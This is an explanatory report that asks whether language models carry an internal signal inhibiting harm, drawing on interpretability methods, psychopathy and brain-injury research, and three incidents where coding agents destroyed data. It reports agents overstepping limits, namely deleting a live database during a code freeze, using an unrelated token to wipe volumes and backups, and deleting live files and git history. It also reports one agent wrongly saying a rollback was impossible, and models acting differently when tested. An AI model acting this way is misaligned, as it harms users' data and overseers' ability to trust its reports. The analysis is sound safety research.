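# Do language models have an internal signal that inhibits harmful behaviour?

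## The claim and what would count as an inhibitory signal

Large language models are programs that write text, and many can now also run commands on a computer, send email or edit a company's code. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests and avoid doing damage. Some do damage anyway and can afterwards describe it accurately and apologise well, which has led critics to compare them with psychopaths.

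Jason Hubbard's opinion essay *The Psychopathic AI* (2026) compares leading language models to psychopaths in terms specific enough to check. Hubbard writes that a psychopath can describe harm and produce a perfect apology, but "None of it produces the internal signal that would inhibit the harmful behavior". Hubbard calls the models "structurally identical" and says the later stages of their training cut a link that earlier models had. Hubbard, the founder of a company named Sacred Loop AI, labels the passage "my opinion" but elsewhere calls the same thesis "a precise structural description". The essay reports no new measurements. It relies on other people's papers about the side effects of training, web articles, and Hubbard's saved conversations with Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. It describes no attempt to look inside a model for the missing signal, which is a large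 gap in an argument about models' internals.

The analogy appeared in headlines as early as 2018, before the essay. Nerantzi (2025) collects these headlines in *"All AIs are Psychopaths"?* and asks what, if anything, they get right. Nerantzi's answer is that psychopaths and AI agents both lack moral emotions such as guilt but can still pursue goals efficiently. A psychopath is a conscious person who could in principle feel guilt but does not, whereas Nerantzi holds that an AI system lacks guilt because there is no good evidence that it feels anything. If guilt has to be a feeling, experiments on a model's behaviour will add little evidence about whether the model has it.

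Hubbard's wording leaves more to investigate, because something that inhibits behaviour should have effects whether or not anything feels it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) also separate function from feeling in their study of Claude, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They define "functional emotions" as patterns of behaviour that are modelled on people's and caused by internal representations of emotion concepts, and they state that this does not imply subjective experience. In this report, "inhibitory signal" means an internal state that marks an action as harmful and thereby makes the model less likely to take it. This term does not imply subjective experience either.

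### How a model writes, and how researchers look inside

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the computation again.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent, meaning a model with access to a command line, to free some disk space. The agent lists the folders, finds a large one named `photos_backup`, and starts writing a delete command. It writes the command one token at a time, and a separate program then executes it. Just before the folder's name, the model's probabilities might favour `photos_backup`, or `tmp`, or abandoning the command to ask the user a question. If the model has any internal restraint, that restraint has to affect those probabilities before the command is complete.

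What happens between the text and the probabilities is arithmetic. Each token starts out as a list of numbers, 5,120 of them in the open model Qwen3-32B, and this list passes through a stack of layers, 64 in that model. A layer does two things: it brings in information from earlier tokens, and it transforms the list at each token separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the rule that matters most here, which is that a layer adds its result to the list and passes the sum on:

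new list = old list + what the layer computed from it

Researchers call the running list the residual stream, and they call the numbers the model computes along the way its activations. Each layer adds to the list, so an early layer's contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the list into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

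Training sets the weights, the fixed numbers that determine all this. In pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of mostly human writing. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that what a person does next often depends on their emotional state, so representing emotions should help a model predict text. Representing harm presumably helps too, since so much fiction, news and law is about it. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. In Anthropic's "persona selection model" account, the model fills in the "Assistant" turns of a dialogue, much as it might continue a character's lines in a play, and developers train that character to be helpful and harmless.

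To find a concept among thousands of activations, researchers usually look for a direction, which is a pattern across all the activations. The stronger the concept, the further the activations move along that direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts take this form. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) finds good support for the weak version, that some concepts take this form, and reports that the strong version, that all concepts do, fails in some models. Most of the tools in use could therefore miss a harm signal that takes a more complicated form.

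The simplest way to find a direction is to run the model on texts that have some property and on texts that lack it, average the activations in each set, and take the difference, *v*. A probe reads the direction with a simple calculation that estimates from the activations whether the property is present. Steering replaces the activations *z* with *z* + α*v* while the model runs, where α sets the size and sign of the change. Ablation removes something, for instance by setting part of the activations to zero or to their average value, to see what the model can no longer do.

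Sofroniew and colleagues used most of these methods on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all of them. To check that the resulting vectors responded to meaning and not to particular words, they kept a sentence about taking Tylenol for back pain nearly constant and varied the dose from safe to dangerous. The readings changed with the dose. Steering with the "hostile" vector while the model processed the description of an activity lowered the model's stated preference for that activity by an average of 303 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, while steering with the "blissful" vector raised it by 212.

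Unlike the methods above, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require researchers to know in advance which concept to look for. It is a small, separate network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few patterns at a time from a dictionary. The dictionary typically has 16 to 128 times as many patterns as an activation vector has numbers. Researchers label each pattern, or feature, by the text that triggers it. The reconstruction loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when OpenAI's researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the pretraining compute. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining data generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat data have one. If a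 search finds no features related to harm, the SAE may have missed a signal that exists in the model.

### Four tests

With those tools, "the model has an inhibitory signal" becomes a claim that can fail. It should pass four tests.

1. Representation: before the model acts, some internal state separates harmful actions from harmless ones.
2. Causation: strengthening that state makes harmful actions rarer, and removing it makes them more common.
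3. Specificity: the state does not suppress harmless actions as much.
4. Generality: the state works across different kinds of harm, and on the model's own actions as well as on users' requests.

Representation is the easiest of these to pass. In the loosest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) distinguishes, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, whether or not the information influences behaviour. A person's heart rate represents their excitement in this sense. By that standard, a model given "delete `photos_backup`" almost certainly represents something different from one given "delete `tmp`", if only because the words differ.

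*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example of how a probe can find information that a network contains but doesn't use. A toy network takes three numbers, *i*, *j* and *k*, computes three internal quantities, *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*, and outputs only the second. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the internal quantities are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first quantity recovers *i* + *j* perfectly for every input, but overwriting the 5 with 100 leaves the output at 9. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat probes as a source of hypotheses that interventions must then confirm.

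Philosophers have a stricter notion of representation. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies three criteria: the state carries information, the system uses it, and the state can be wrong. The third criterion suggests a good experiment. If `photos_backup` is a redundant copy that the user no longer wants, but the candidate state is high and the agent stops, the mistake is decent evidence that the state is what stops the agent, since there was no actual harm to respond to.

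Showing that an internal state inhibits harmful behaviour requires both adding the state and removing it, because either test can mislead on its own. Steering a model hard enough in almost any direction may disrupt it, and a model that writes gibberish can't carry out harmful actions such as deleting files. A drop in harmful actions after steering is therefore weak evidence without a comparison against steering in random directions with the same strength. Removal can miss a real inhibitory effect, because networks sometimes have backup parts that do the job of a part that researchers knock out, so harmful actions may not rise.

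The signal must be specific to harmful behaviour, because one that suppressed all behaviour would also pass the causation test. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) identifies something similar, a vector that governs whether an agent calls a tool at all. The vector generalises across tools, subject areas and phrasings of the request. Turning it down would presumably protect the photographs, but it would also stop the agent from opening a calendar.

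A probe can fail to generalise because it has learned a stand-in for the concept it is meant to detect. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a case from the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann in which probes for truth did badly on negated sentences, most likely because they had learned something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. A probe for harm could similarly learn to respond to weapons vocabulary or an angry tone.

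The second half of the generality test, which covers the model's own actions, may be the harder one. Results from chat are weak evidence about agents for two reasons. First, much of the research on refusal starts with a harmful request, whereas the request to free disk space is harmless, and so is everything the agent does before the delete command. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) studies such cases, where a series of tool calls is unsafe though no single message in it is harmful. This kind of risk could be read from a model's activations, but along a direction nearly at right angles to the one for harmful content, so a probe for harmful messages would mostly miss it. Second, refusal weakens when tools are available. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026), all eight models refused harmful requests significantly less often once the prompt described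 the available tools, even before any instruction to use them.

The four tests do not settle whether a model's descriptions of harm and its apologies draw on the same state that restrains it. A model could pass all four and still produce its apologies through an unrelated mechanism. Hubbard's charge, that the model has the words but lacks the restraint, requires the two to be separate. Researchers can test this by removing the state and observing how both change. If the agent deletes more backups but describes the damage as well as before, its descriptions and its restraint depend at least partly on different mechanisms. If both get worse, they depend on something in common.

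### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Even if the agent deletes the photographs, a signal inside the model may have made the deletion less likely, because every token is the outcome of many contributions added together.

A model whose harm signal is outweighed can behave much like a model with no harm signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the instruction to free space adds 5 to the score for deleting backups, relative to asking the user first, and a harm signal subtracts 3. The total is +2, which the logistic formula converts to an 88% chance of deletion. Without the harm signal, the total would be +5 and the chance 99%. An observer who watches a handful of runs sees an agent that deletes backups in either case. Intervening on the signal distinguishes the two models. Doubling it to −6 lowers the total to −1 and the chance of deletion to 27%, while a model without a signal has nothing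 to double. The two models would presumably need different remedies.

Tool use seems to work somewhat like this. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* finds that an agent's setup instructions create a constant push towards calling a tool, and that the content of the request suppresses this push when no call is needed. The finding concerns unnecessary calls, not harmful ones, but it shows that a model's restraint can come from reducing a push to act, and that the reduction can be too small to prevent the action.

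A model can also have a signal that is poorly connected to its choice of action. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download) simulated workplace scenarios in which an action was possible but against policy. They posed each scenario in two forms, one asking for a verdict of ALLOW or BLOCK on the action and the other offering a choice among tool calls. Qwen3-32B gave the correct verdict but still preferred the forbidden action in 16 of the 60 test scenarios, Mistral-Small-3.2 in 35, and Gemma3-27B in all 60.

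The information about whether a case was permitted or forbidden was still present when the models chose between actions. A probe that Chen and colleagues trained only on activations from the verdict form also worked on activations from the choice form. Given one permitted and one forbidden case, it ranked them correctly 88% of the time in Qwen, 84% in Gemma and 76% in Mistral, at the best layer for each. But steering along the direction that reliably pushed verdicts towards BLOCK moved the preference among actions only 1.0% to 3.6% as far as equally strong steering along a direction derived from the action choice itself. These models therefore pass the representation test, but the state behind their verdicts comes close to failing the causation test.

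This is closer to Hubbard's picture than the plain absence of a signal would be, since the models give the right verdicts but the internal states behind those verdicts do little to restrain them. The directions that controlled verdicts did overlap slightly with those that controlled actions, by 2.5% in one layer of Qwen against 0.3% for random directions. When Chen and colleagues put a BLOCK verdict into the prompt as text, preferences shifted strongly in all three models, an effect that the internal state behind the model's own verdict mostly lacked. The experiment covers only compliance with workplace policy, which is narrower than harm, and it scores how probable each candidate action was rather than having an agent act on real files.

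Good behaviour is no easier to interpret. The agent may leave `photos_backup` alone because `tmp` was larger and deleting it freed enough space. In that case the agent never came close to deleting the photographs, and we can't tell from the run what would have happened if it had. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the inputs never elicit a behaviour, the components responsible for it stay inactive, so methods that look for strongly active components miss them. Sharkey and colleagues add that a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. Good behaviour starts to count as evidence of restraint only in runs where the agent had a real chance of producing the harmful command. One way to check this is to look at the token probabilities just before the folder's name.

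## Knowing and inhibiting in people: evidence from psychopathy and brain injury

Hubbard's comparison depends on two assumptions about psychopaths, that they know what harm is and that they lack whatever stops other people from causing it. Psychologists have tested both for decades, and the results are too mixed to fully support the comparison.

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose main signs are callousness, a lack of guilt, manipulativeness and poor self-control. Researchers usually assess prisoners with a 20-item checklist developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. They give questionnaires to students and members of the public, who can score fairly high without having the disorder.

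### Blair's violence inhibition mechanism

Some social animals stop attacking when the other animal submits. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have something similar, a "violence inhibition mechanism" that responds to signs of distress. Suppose a child hits another child to get a toy. The victim cries, the crying sets off an unpleasant response in the attacker, and the attacker backs away. If this happens often enough, the child comes to associate hitting with the unpleasant response, has that response when about to hit someone, and holds back.

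The learned part matters more for AI agents, because an agent about to delete `photos_backup` doesn't see anyone in distress. In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair treats this learning as ordinary conditioning in which the victim's distress is the punishment. Blair thinks distress teaches better than a smack from a parent, because it is there whenever the child hurts someone. A parent has to be around to give the smack, and the child may learn to fear the parent instead of the act.

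Blair describes the learning with a model made of simple units and connections, in which a connection grows whenever the units at both ends are active together. In its simplest form, the rule would be:

growth of connection = learning rate × activity of the "hitting" unit × strength of the response to distress

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the activity of the "hitting" unit is 1 (all the numbers here are invented). A child whose response to distress has strength 1 gains 0.1 per fight. A child whose response has strength 0.2 gains 0.02, so this child needs fifty fights to learn what the first learns in ten.

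If the response is weak, the person's body should therefore react less to other people's distress, and the person should be slow to learn to avoid hurting people. Parents should have less success when they draw the child's attention to the victim's feelings. Blair cites a study by Wootton and colleagues (1997) that found this in children with the emotional problems of psychopathy. The ability to work out what other people think should be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the mechanism.

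The mechanism can't fully explain moral judgement. Film of earthquake victims distresses people, but they don't conclude that the earthquake was morally wrong. To make a moral judgement, people also need to know who did what and whether it was intentional.

### What psychopathic people know, feel and do

The prediction about understanding other minds has held up well. Blair (2005) counts four studies of whether psychopathic people can work out what others are thinking. Three found no impairment, and the fourth used an unusual measure.

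Evidence on bodily responses also mostly favours Blair. Blair and colleagues showed prisoners pictures of threatening things and of people in distress while measuring skin conductance, which rises with arousal. Prisoners without psychopathy responded about equally to both, but psychopathic prisoners responded less to distress than to threat. Blair cites two older experiments with similar results and one that failed to find the difference. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses* compared people with high and low scores for callousness, and only the low scorers' heart rates responded more to distressing pictures than to neutral ones.

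The weakness may not be specific to other people's distress. Blair reports that psychopathic prisoners also show smaller skin responses than other prisoners while waiting to receive an electric shock. Blair's later account places the problem in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in learning from unpleasant events of all kinds. This account fits the shock results better, but it suggests that the missing signal is less specific to harm.

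In his 1995 paper, Blair also predicted that psychopaths would have trouble telling moral rules from conventions. Children can do this from about age three. They say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. The psychopathic prisoners Blair tested did not make this distinction, and they were less likely than other prisoners to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why something was wrong.

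Neil Levy's *Psychopaths and blame* calls the account of psychopaths built on this task "highly controversial". The sample was small, and the prisoners made an odd error: they tended to say that every transgression was wrong no matter who allowed it. Nerantzi describes the opposite result, in which psychopaths treated all transgressions as breaches of convention. Under either description, the prisoners said that hitting was wrong. They may have wanted to look law-abiding, which would explain why they were so strict about talking in class.

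The best evidence on moral judgement more generally is a meta-analysis, *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016), which pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would kill five people. Others asked people to rank the reasons for a decision. Psychopathic traits correlated at 0.16 with unusual choices in the dilemmas and at 0.10 with less advanced reasoning, though the second correlation was not statistically significant. The average correlation was 0.18 in published samples and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so the true relationship may be weaker.

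These numbers are small. With a correlation of 0.16, psychopathic traits account for under 3% of the variation in people's choices. Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopathic people may well understand morality but not care much about it.

However, judging by the meta-analysis's list of samples, only about 400 participants came from forensic or psychiatric settings, and the rest were students and members of the public. Marshall and colleagues found no difference between types of sample, but they warn that they had little power to detect one. They also left out the task about moral rules and conventions. Cardinale and Marsh argue in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* that the usual dilemmas miss the deficit because they test abstract principles. When they asked separately about causing distress, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgements.

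"Knowing right from wrong" also covers both what society condemns and what a person finds acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an experiment that asked some participants about society's view and others about their own. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ somewhat from other people on both. In a separate analysis, Marshall and colleagues found that people with more psychopathic traits gave less weight to harm when asked what matters morally, with a correlation of −0.26. So the first half of Hubbard's assumption is roughly right, but psychopaths' moral knowledge isn't fully intact.

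Much less of this research measures what people do. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 102 French students. Those with high levels of psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would choose, but not in what they judged right. The choices were hypothetical, so this study did not measure actual behaviour either.

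In *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022) looked more directly at action. They measured how much a cue holds back people's actions once they have learned to associate it with something unpleasant. The cue had less effect on violent offenders with psychopathic tendencies. This effect of a learned response on action is the last step in Blair's account, although the experiment concerned unpleasant cues in general and not a victim's distress.

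Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, who wrote *Psychopathy Unmasked*, thinks most of this picture is wrong. *Time to Turn Psychopathy Over to AI?* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes Larsen as writing that people diagnosed with psychopathy are "entirely indistinguishable from normal controls" in empathy experiments. Larsen says much the same about their impulse control and bodily signs of emotion. The skin-conductance results are hard to reconcile with "entirely", but they come from small groups of prisoners, and much of the supporting work is Blair's own.

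If Larsen is right, psychopaths have the normal responses and cause harm anyway. They would then be a poor analogy for a language model that lacks a harm signal, and would more closely resemble the model in the previous section whose instructions outweigh its harm signal.

Both sides could be partly right. Keysers and Gazzola (2014) distinguish the ability to empathise from the tendency to do so. Psychopathic people's brains responded almost normally when researchers told them to empathise, but more weakly without the instruction. Researchers may therefore find no deficit when they ask participants to think about someone's feelings, but a large one when they only show them a crying face.

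### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Brain injuries allow a more direct test because the injured person has clearly lost something. Most of the relevant research concerns the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain that helps bring emotion into decisions. Aryaman Agrawal's *The Deterrence Deficit* (2026), a proposal for a laboratory to study amoral AI, relies on several of these studies.

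Anderson and colleagues (1999) examined two people whose damage occurred early in life. Both had normal intelligence, but their moral reasoning never developed beyond self-interest and avoiding punishment. Taber-Thomas and colleagues (2014) studied eight people with early damage and found that those with more damage had larger deficits in moral development. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) tested six people whose damage occurred in adulthood. These people still had their moral knowledge, but they were unusually willing to sacrifice one person to save several in emotionally difficult dilemmas.

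Agrawal compares AI systems to people with early brain damage, since neither ever had the working circuit. But those people don't fit the criticism that a system can talk about morality but lacks restraint, because they had trouble with moral reasoning too. This suggests that children need the emotional response in order to learn moral reasoning properly. People injured as adults fit better, because they kept their moral knowledge. However, the change was in their answers to imaginary dilemmas, such as choosing to sacrifice one person to save five. Many philosophers would defend those answers, so they are poor evidence of a failure of restraint.

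The loss may not be specific to morality either. Nerantzi retells the case of Elliot, a businessman whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio studied after a tumour and surgery had damaged his frontal lobe. Elliot became emotionally numb, took foolish risks and could hardly choose a time for a doctor's appointment. What he lost would fail the previous section's test of specificity, because the loss affected decisions of every kind.

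### From people to AI systems

Agrawal's argument that AI systems can't care about harm runs as follows:

1. AI laboratories are converging on designs that resemble complementary learning systems, a theory of how the brain stores and consolidates memories.
2. That theory explains learning and memory. It doesn't explain subjective experience, and no current theory of consciousness suggests that such designs would produce any.
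3. In every known case, caring about harm rests on subjective experience, and nobody has demonstrated a purely computational substitute.
4. Therefore these systems can follow rules, track consequences and avoid harm, but they can't care about it.

The first premise has little support from the labs that matter most. Agrawal lists papers from Google, Meta, DeepSeek and Huawei, among others, but notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published no architecture research in this area. The argument could still hold without this premise, because the second and third would apply to almost any AI system that learns.

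The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Every known case is a human being, in whom the feeling comes together with a body, a childhood and a great deal of unconscious processing, and the clinical studies can't separate these. Skin conductance and brain scans measure a response, but they can't show whether the conscious feeling inhibited the behaviour or merely accompanied the response. *The Deterrence Deficit* concedes that the step from valuing outcomes emotionally to conscious experience is "a philosophical inference, not empirical proof".

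Even if true, the three premises don't show that a system without feeling has no restraint. Before the steam engine, all known powered land transport relied on muscles, but it would have been wrong to infer that nothing without muscles could pull a cart. Agrawal's conclusion is weaker anyway, since it allows that these systems can have rules and harm-avoidance. Getting from there to Hubbard's claim requires the further assumption that only caring can inhibit harmful behaviour. Blair's account gives some reason to doubt this assumption, because its units and connections could run on a computer and its learning rule doesn't refer to feeling. The mechanism could therefore work without feeling in principle, though this doesn't show that a language model has learned anything similar.

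The argument still has some force. People whose emotional responses are weak or damaged often show poorer judgement and behaviour, so anyone who expects restraint from a system without feelings should be able to explain where the restraint comes from. That is a reason to look inside the system, but we can't infer from human cases what we will find there.

Nerantzi makes the stronger claim that to understand what it means to harm someone, "one must have experiential knowledge of pain", which would rule out any system that can't suffer. To support this, Nerantzi cites a study by Brislin and colleagues (2016) in which psychopathic people tolerated more pain than others, and those who felt less pain cared less about other people's. However, *The Deterrence Deficit* cites Decety and Yoder (2016), who report that psychopaths respond normally to their own pain but weakly to other people's. If so,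 knowing what pain feels like isn't enough to produce concern, though it might still be necessary for fully understanding harm.

Nerantzi's own account of emotion allows for restraint without that understanding. When someone meets a bear, they judge it dangerous, their heart races, they feel afraid, their face changes, they want to run, and their attention narrows. Feeling afraid is only one of these six components. A system that judged an action harmful, attended to the harm and became less likely to go ahead would have three of the other five. Those three would be enough for an inhibitory signal, even if the signal wasn't guilt.

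The psychopaths in the analogy with AI also differ from those in much of the evidence. Nerantzi compares AI with "subclinical" psychopaths, who are callous but rational and strategic, and explicitly excludes impulsive ones. But much of the evidence that psychopaths respond weakly to distress comes from prisoners, whose poor impulse control may account for some of the harm they do.

### Measuring knowledge, response and action separately

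The human research does offer a method. Psychologists measure separately what people know, how they respond and what they do, then look for a dissociation, in which people lose one ability and keep another. For example, Blair reviews evidence that autistic people often have difficulty working out what others think, but finds only weak evidence that they respond less to others' emotions. People with psychopathy show roughly the opposite pattern. If one task were simply harder, both groups should do worse on it, so the opposite patterns suggest that the two abilities rely at least partly on different mechanisms.

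For the coding agent, the knowledge is its judgement that deleting someone's only photographs would be harmful. The response is whatever internal state arises as it starts to write the command, and the action is the command itself. Keysers and Gazzola's distinction suggests measuring the response in some runs without any mention of harm, because an agent that has just answered a question about harm may have an internal state that would not have arisen if it had only been given the task.

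## Apologies after real incidents and what they can report

When an AI agent destroys someone's data, the user is usually left with a log of commands and whatever the agent wrote afterwards. The press tends to call that text an apology or a confession. It may reveal very little about the agent's state when it acted, although it often reads well, which makes comparisons like Hubbard's tempting.

### Three incidents

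In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. Fortune (2025) reported that, by Lemkin's account, the agent deleted the live database during a "code and action freeze", losing records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

Lemkin discovered the loss and asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent confirmed that it had and listed what it had done wrong. It cited the instruction "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Lemkin then asked it to rate the severity of its actions out of 100, and it answered 95.

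The agent's apology was also wrong about what Lemkin most needed to know, which was whether he could recover the database. The agent told him a rollback could not restore it, but he tried one and it worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's quick-start guide, quoted by the technology site The Stack, described a rollback that also reverses database changes.

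Lemkin apparently gave the instruction before the deletion, but it is less clear whether the model still had it in its context, the text it was working from. The public evidence consists mostly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and agents often drop or summarise older text in long sessions. Lemkin also complained of having told the agent something "eleven times in ALL CAPS", but this may not concern the deletion, because in The Register's article the complaint follows a description of 4,000 fictional people the agent had added to a database.

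The evidence about rules is better for the second incident, on 24 April 2026. Jer Crane describes it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026). It happened at Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms. Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it encountered mismatched credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data.

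To do this, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway's tokens all had full permissions, so this one could delete volumes too. A single command, with no confirmation step, took nine seconds to delete the production database and the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. PocketOS got its data back two days later, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

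When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted two rules. One was a blunt instruction never to guess, and the other began "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands" and made an exception for explicit requests. The agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. According to Mallett's headline, the agent apologised, but in the text Crane quotes it admits fault without expressing regret.

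Crane reports that the rules match PocketOS's project rules and Cursor's published system prompt, the product's standing instructions to the model. Software normally puts both into the context at the start, so the agent probably had these rules when it acted. The second rule didn't strictly apply, because deleting a storage volume isn't a command in Git, a tool for tracking versions of code. The agent extended the rule in its confession, reasoning that deleting a volume is far worse than the rule's examples. It may not have made that connection before it acted.

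In the third incident, the agent reported the damage itself. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* (2026) described a Reddit post, since deleted, by a developer who had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on TechRadar's reporting, the developer told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

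The eleventh was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another place on the disk, in this case the developer's live files. While clearing out the old environment, the agent followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files. Only about 7,300 were meant to be deleted, and the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The agent also deleted the stored versions in the Git repository that could have restored the project's files.

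The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, which included the words *'I broke something'*, the headline of Fadilpašić (2026). In InternetUA's account the agent admits the mistake but doesn't recite any rules. The relevant rule, to leave the originals alone, was part of the job as the developer described it.

The agent mistook the junctions for real folders, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026). If so, it had the right rule but was wrong about which files it was deleting, and even a strong inhibitory signal would have had little to respond to. Similarly, a person with normal empathy can reverse a car over a bicycle they haven't seen. The PocketOS agent may have made a similar mistake about staging, but it was also using a token that nobody had given it for that purpose, and it had reason to see that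 as a problem whatever the volume contained.

### How an agent produces an apology

An agent writes an apology the same way it writes a delete command, by continuing the transcript one token at a time. The transcript includes the instructions, the commands, their results and the user's latest message.

A model can do this even when it didn't carry out the actions in the transcript. Willison (2025) quotes Claude's reply to a user whose Mac had lost most of its files. Claude read the user's log, found a delete command that ended in `~/`, the user's entire home directory, and explained that "the Claude Code instance" had included this by accident. Claude had only the log from a different session, but its explanation was about as good as the ones agents give for their own mistakes.

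The user's message also affects the reply. Lemkin's question already contained the accusation, the broken rule and the extent of the damage, so the agent could produce much of its confession by agreeing. The tone of an apology is also a poor guide to the damage. Replit's agent described a "catastrophic failure", but the data turned out to be recoverable. By contrast, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* reports that the model responded, "Sorry, typo".

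Writing an apology doesn't change the model's weights. An agent in ordinary use therefore has no equivalent of the learning in Blair's theory. Its apology can affect its later behaviour only if the text stays in the context, or if the software saves it and loads it into later sessions. A developer could separately decide to train a future model on the transcript.

A promise never to do it again can affect an agent only while it is in the agent's context, and even then it is another written instruction, like the ones the agent has just broken. Replit's agent broke a code freeze again on 20 July, after the apologies. Lemkin called this their first exchange of the day, so the apologies may no longer have been in the agent's context.

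### Whether an apology can draw on the earlier state

Some statements in an apology, such as "I ran database commands without permission", are easy to check against the log. "I panicked" is harder to check because it is about the agent's internal state.

Anthropic's 2025 study of introspection, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a model's description of its own state to count as introspection:

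1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends causally on the state, so a different state would have produced a different description.
3. That influence is internal, and the model isn't just inferring the state from text it has already written.
4. The model internally registers that it is in the state before it describes it.

According to Fortune, Replit's agent said it had panicked in response to empty database queries. Anyone reading a log that showed empty results just before a reckless command might also call it panic. The agent could therefore have inferred panic from the log, in which case its statement would fail the third condition even if something like panic had occurred.

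An agent's apology could be based on more than inference from the log. The activations at each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so when the same model rereads the same transcript to write its apology, its activations at the delete command are the same as before, apart from rounding. Each layer can bring in information from earlier tokens, so the apology could draw on the state in which the agent chose the command.

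The original activations can't be recovered if the software has shortened the transcript, removed the model's reasoning from it, or switched to another model. The software also picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the model gave deletion a 27% chance and the software happened to pick it, the activations could show why the chance was 27%, but not why deletion was picked that time.

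Anthropic's researchers tested whether models use this access. In their main experiment, they told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one and what it was about. The model succeeded if it could report the thought. To inject a thought about text in capitals, they steered the model with the difference between its activations on a prompt in capitals and on a control prompt.

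Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time, at the best layer and strength. When the researchers injected nothing, none of the production models they tested reported a thought in 100 trials. With the capitals vector, Opus 4.1 reported noticing something before it had written anything that could have given the concept away, so it wasn't inferring this from its own words. It also called the thought "overly intense", but the researchers warn that details like this may be made up.

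In another test, models could copy out a sentence and also report a concept that the researchers had injected over the same words. When the researchers asked models to think about something unrelated, such as aquariums, while writing a sentence, that concept became stronger in the activations. When they told the models not to think about it, the concept was less strong than when they asked for it, but still above its normal level.

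In the experiment closest to an apology, researchers put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's reply as if the model had written it. In its next turn, the model called the word an accident. When the researchers repeated the test but also inserted the "bread" vector into the activations from before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the model's earlier activations.

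This is good evidence that "I didn't mean to" can depend on something besides the transcript. But the model can get this wrong, since it accepted a word it had never chosen when its earlier activations matched that word. It seems to check whether an output fits its earlier state, which is less than remembering a decision. The test also involved a single word in a short exchange, while an agent's delete command may come after hundreds of other commands. The test doesn't show that a model can report whether it registered harm.

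Other results also give reason not to assume one general ability. The "bread" test was most sensitive to changes at an earlier layer than the injected-thought test, so the two probably rely on different mechanisms. Some older Claude models tended to refuse to take part, and versions trained to avoid refusing did better. A model may therefore report nothing because it tends to refuse, or because it was trained to deny having such states.

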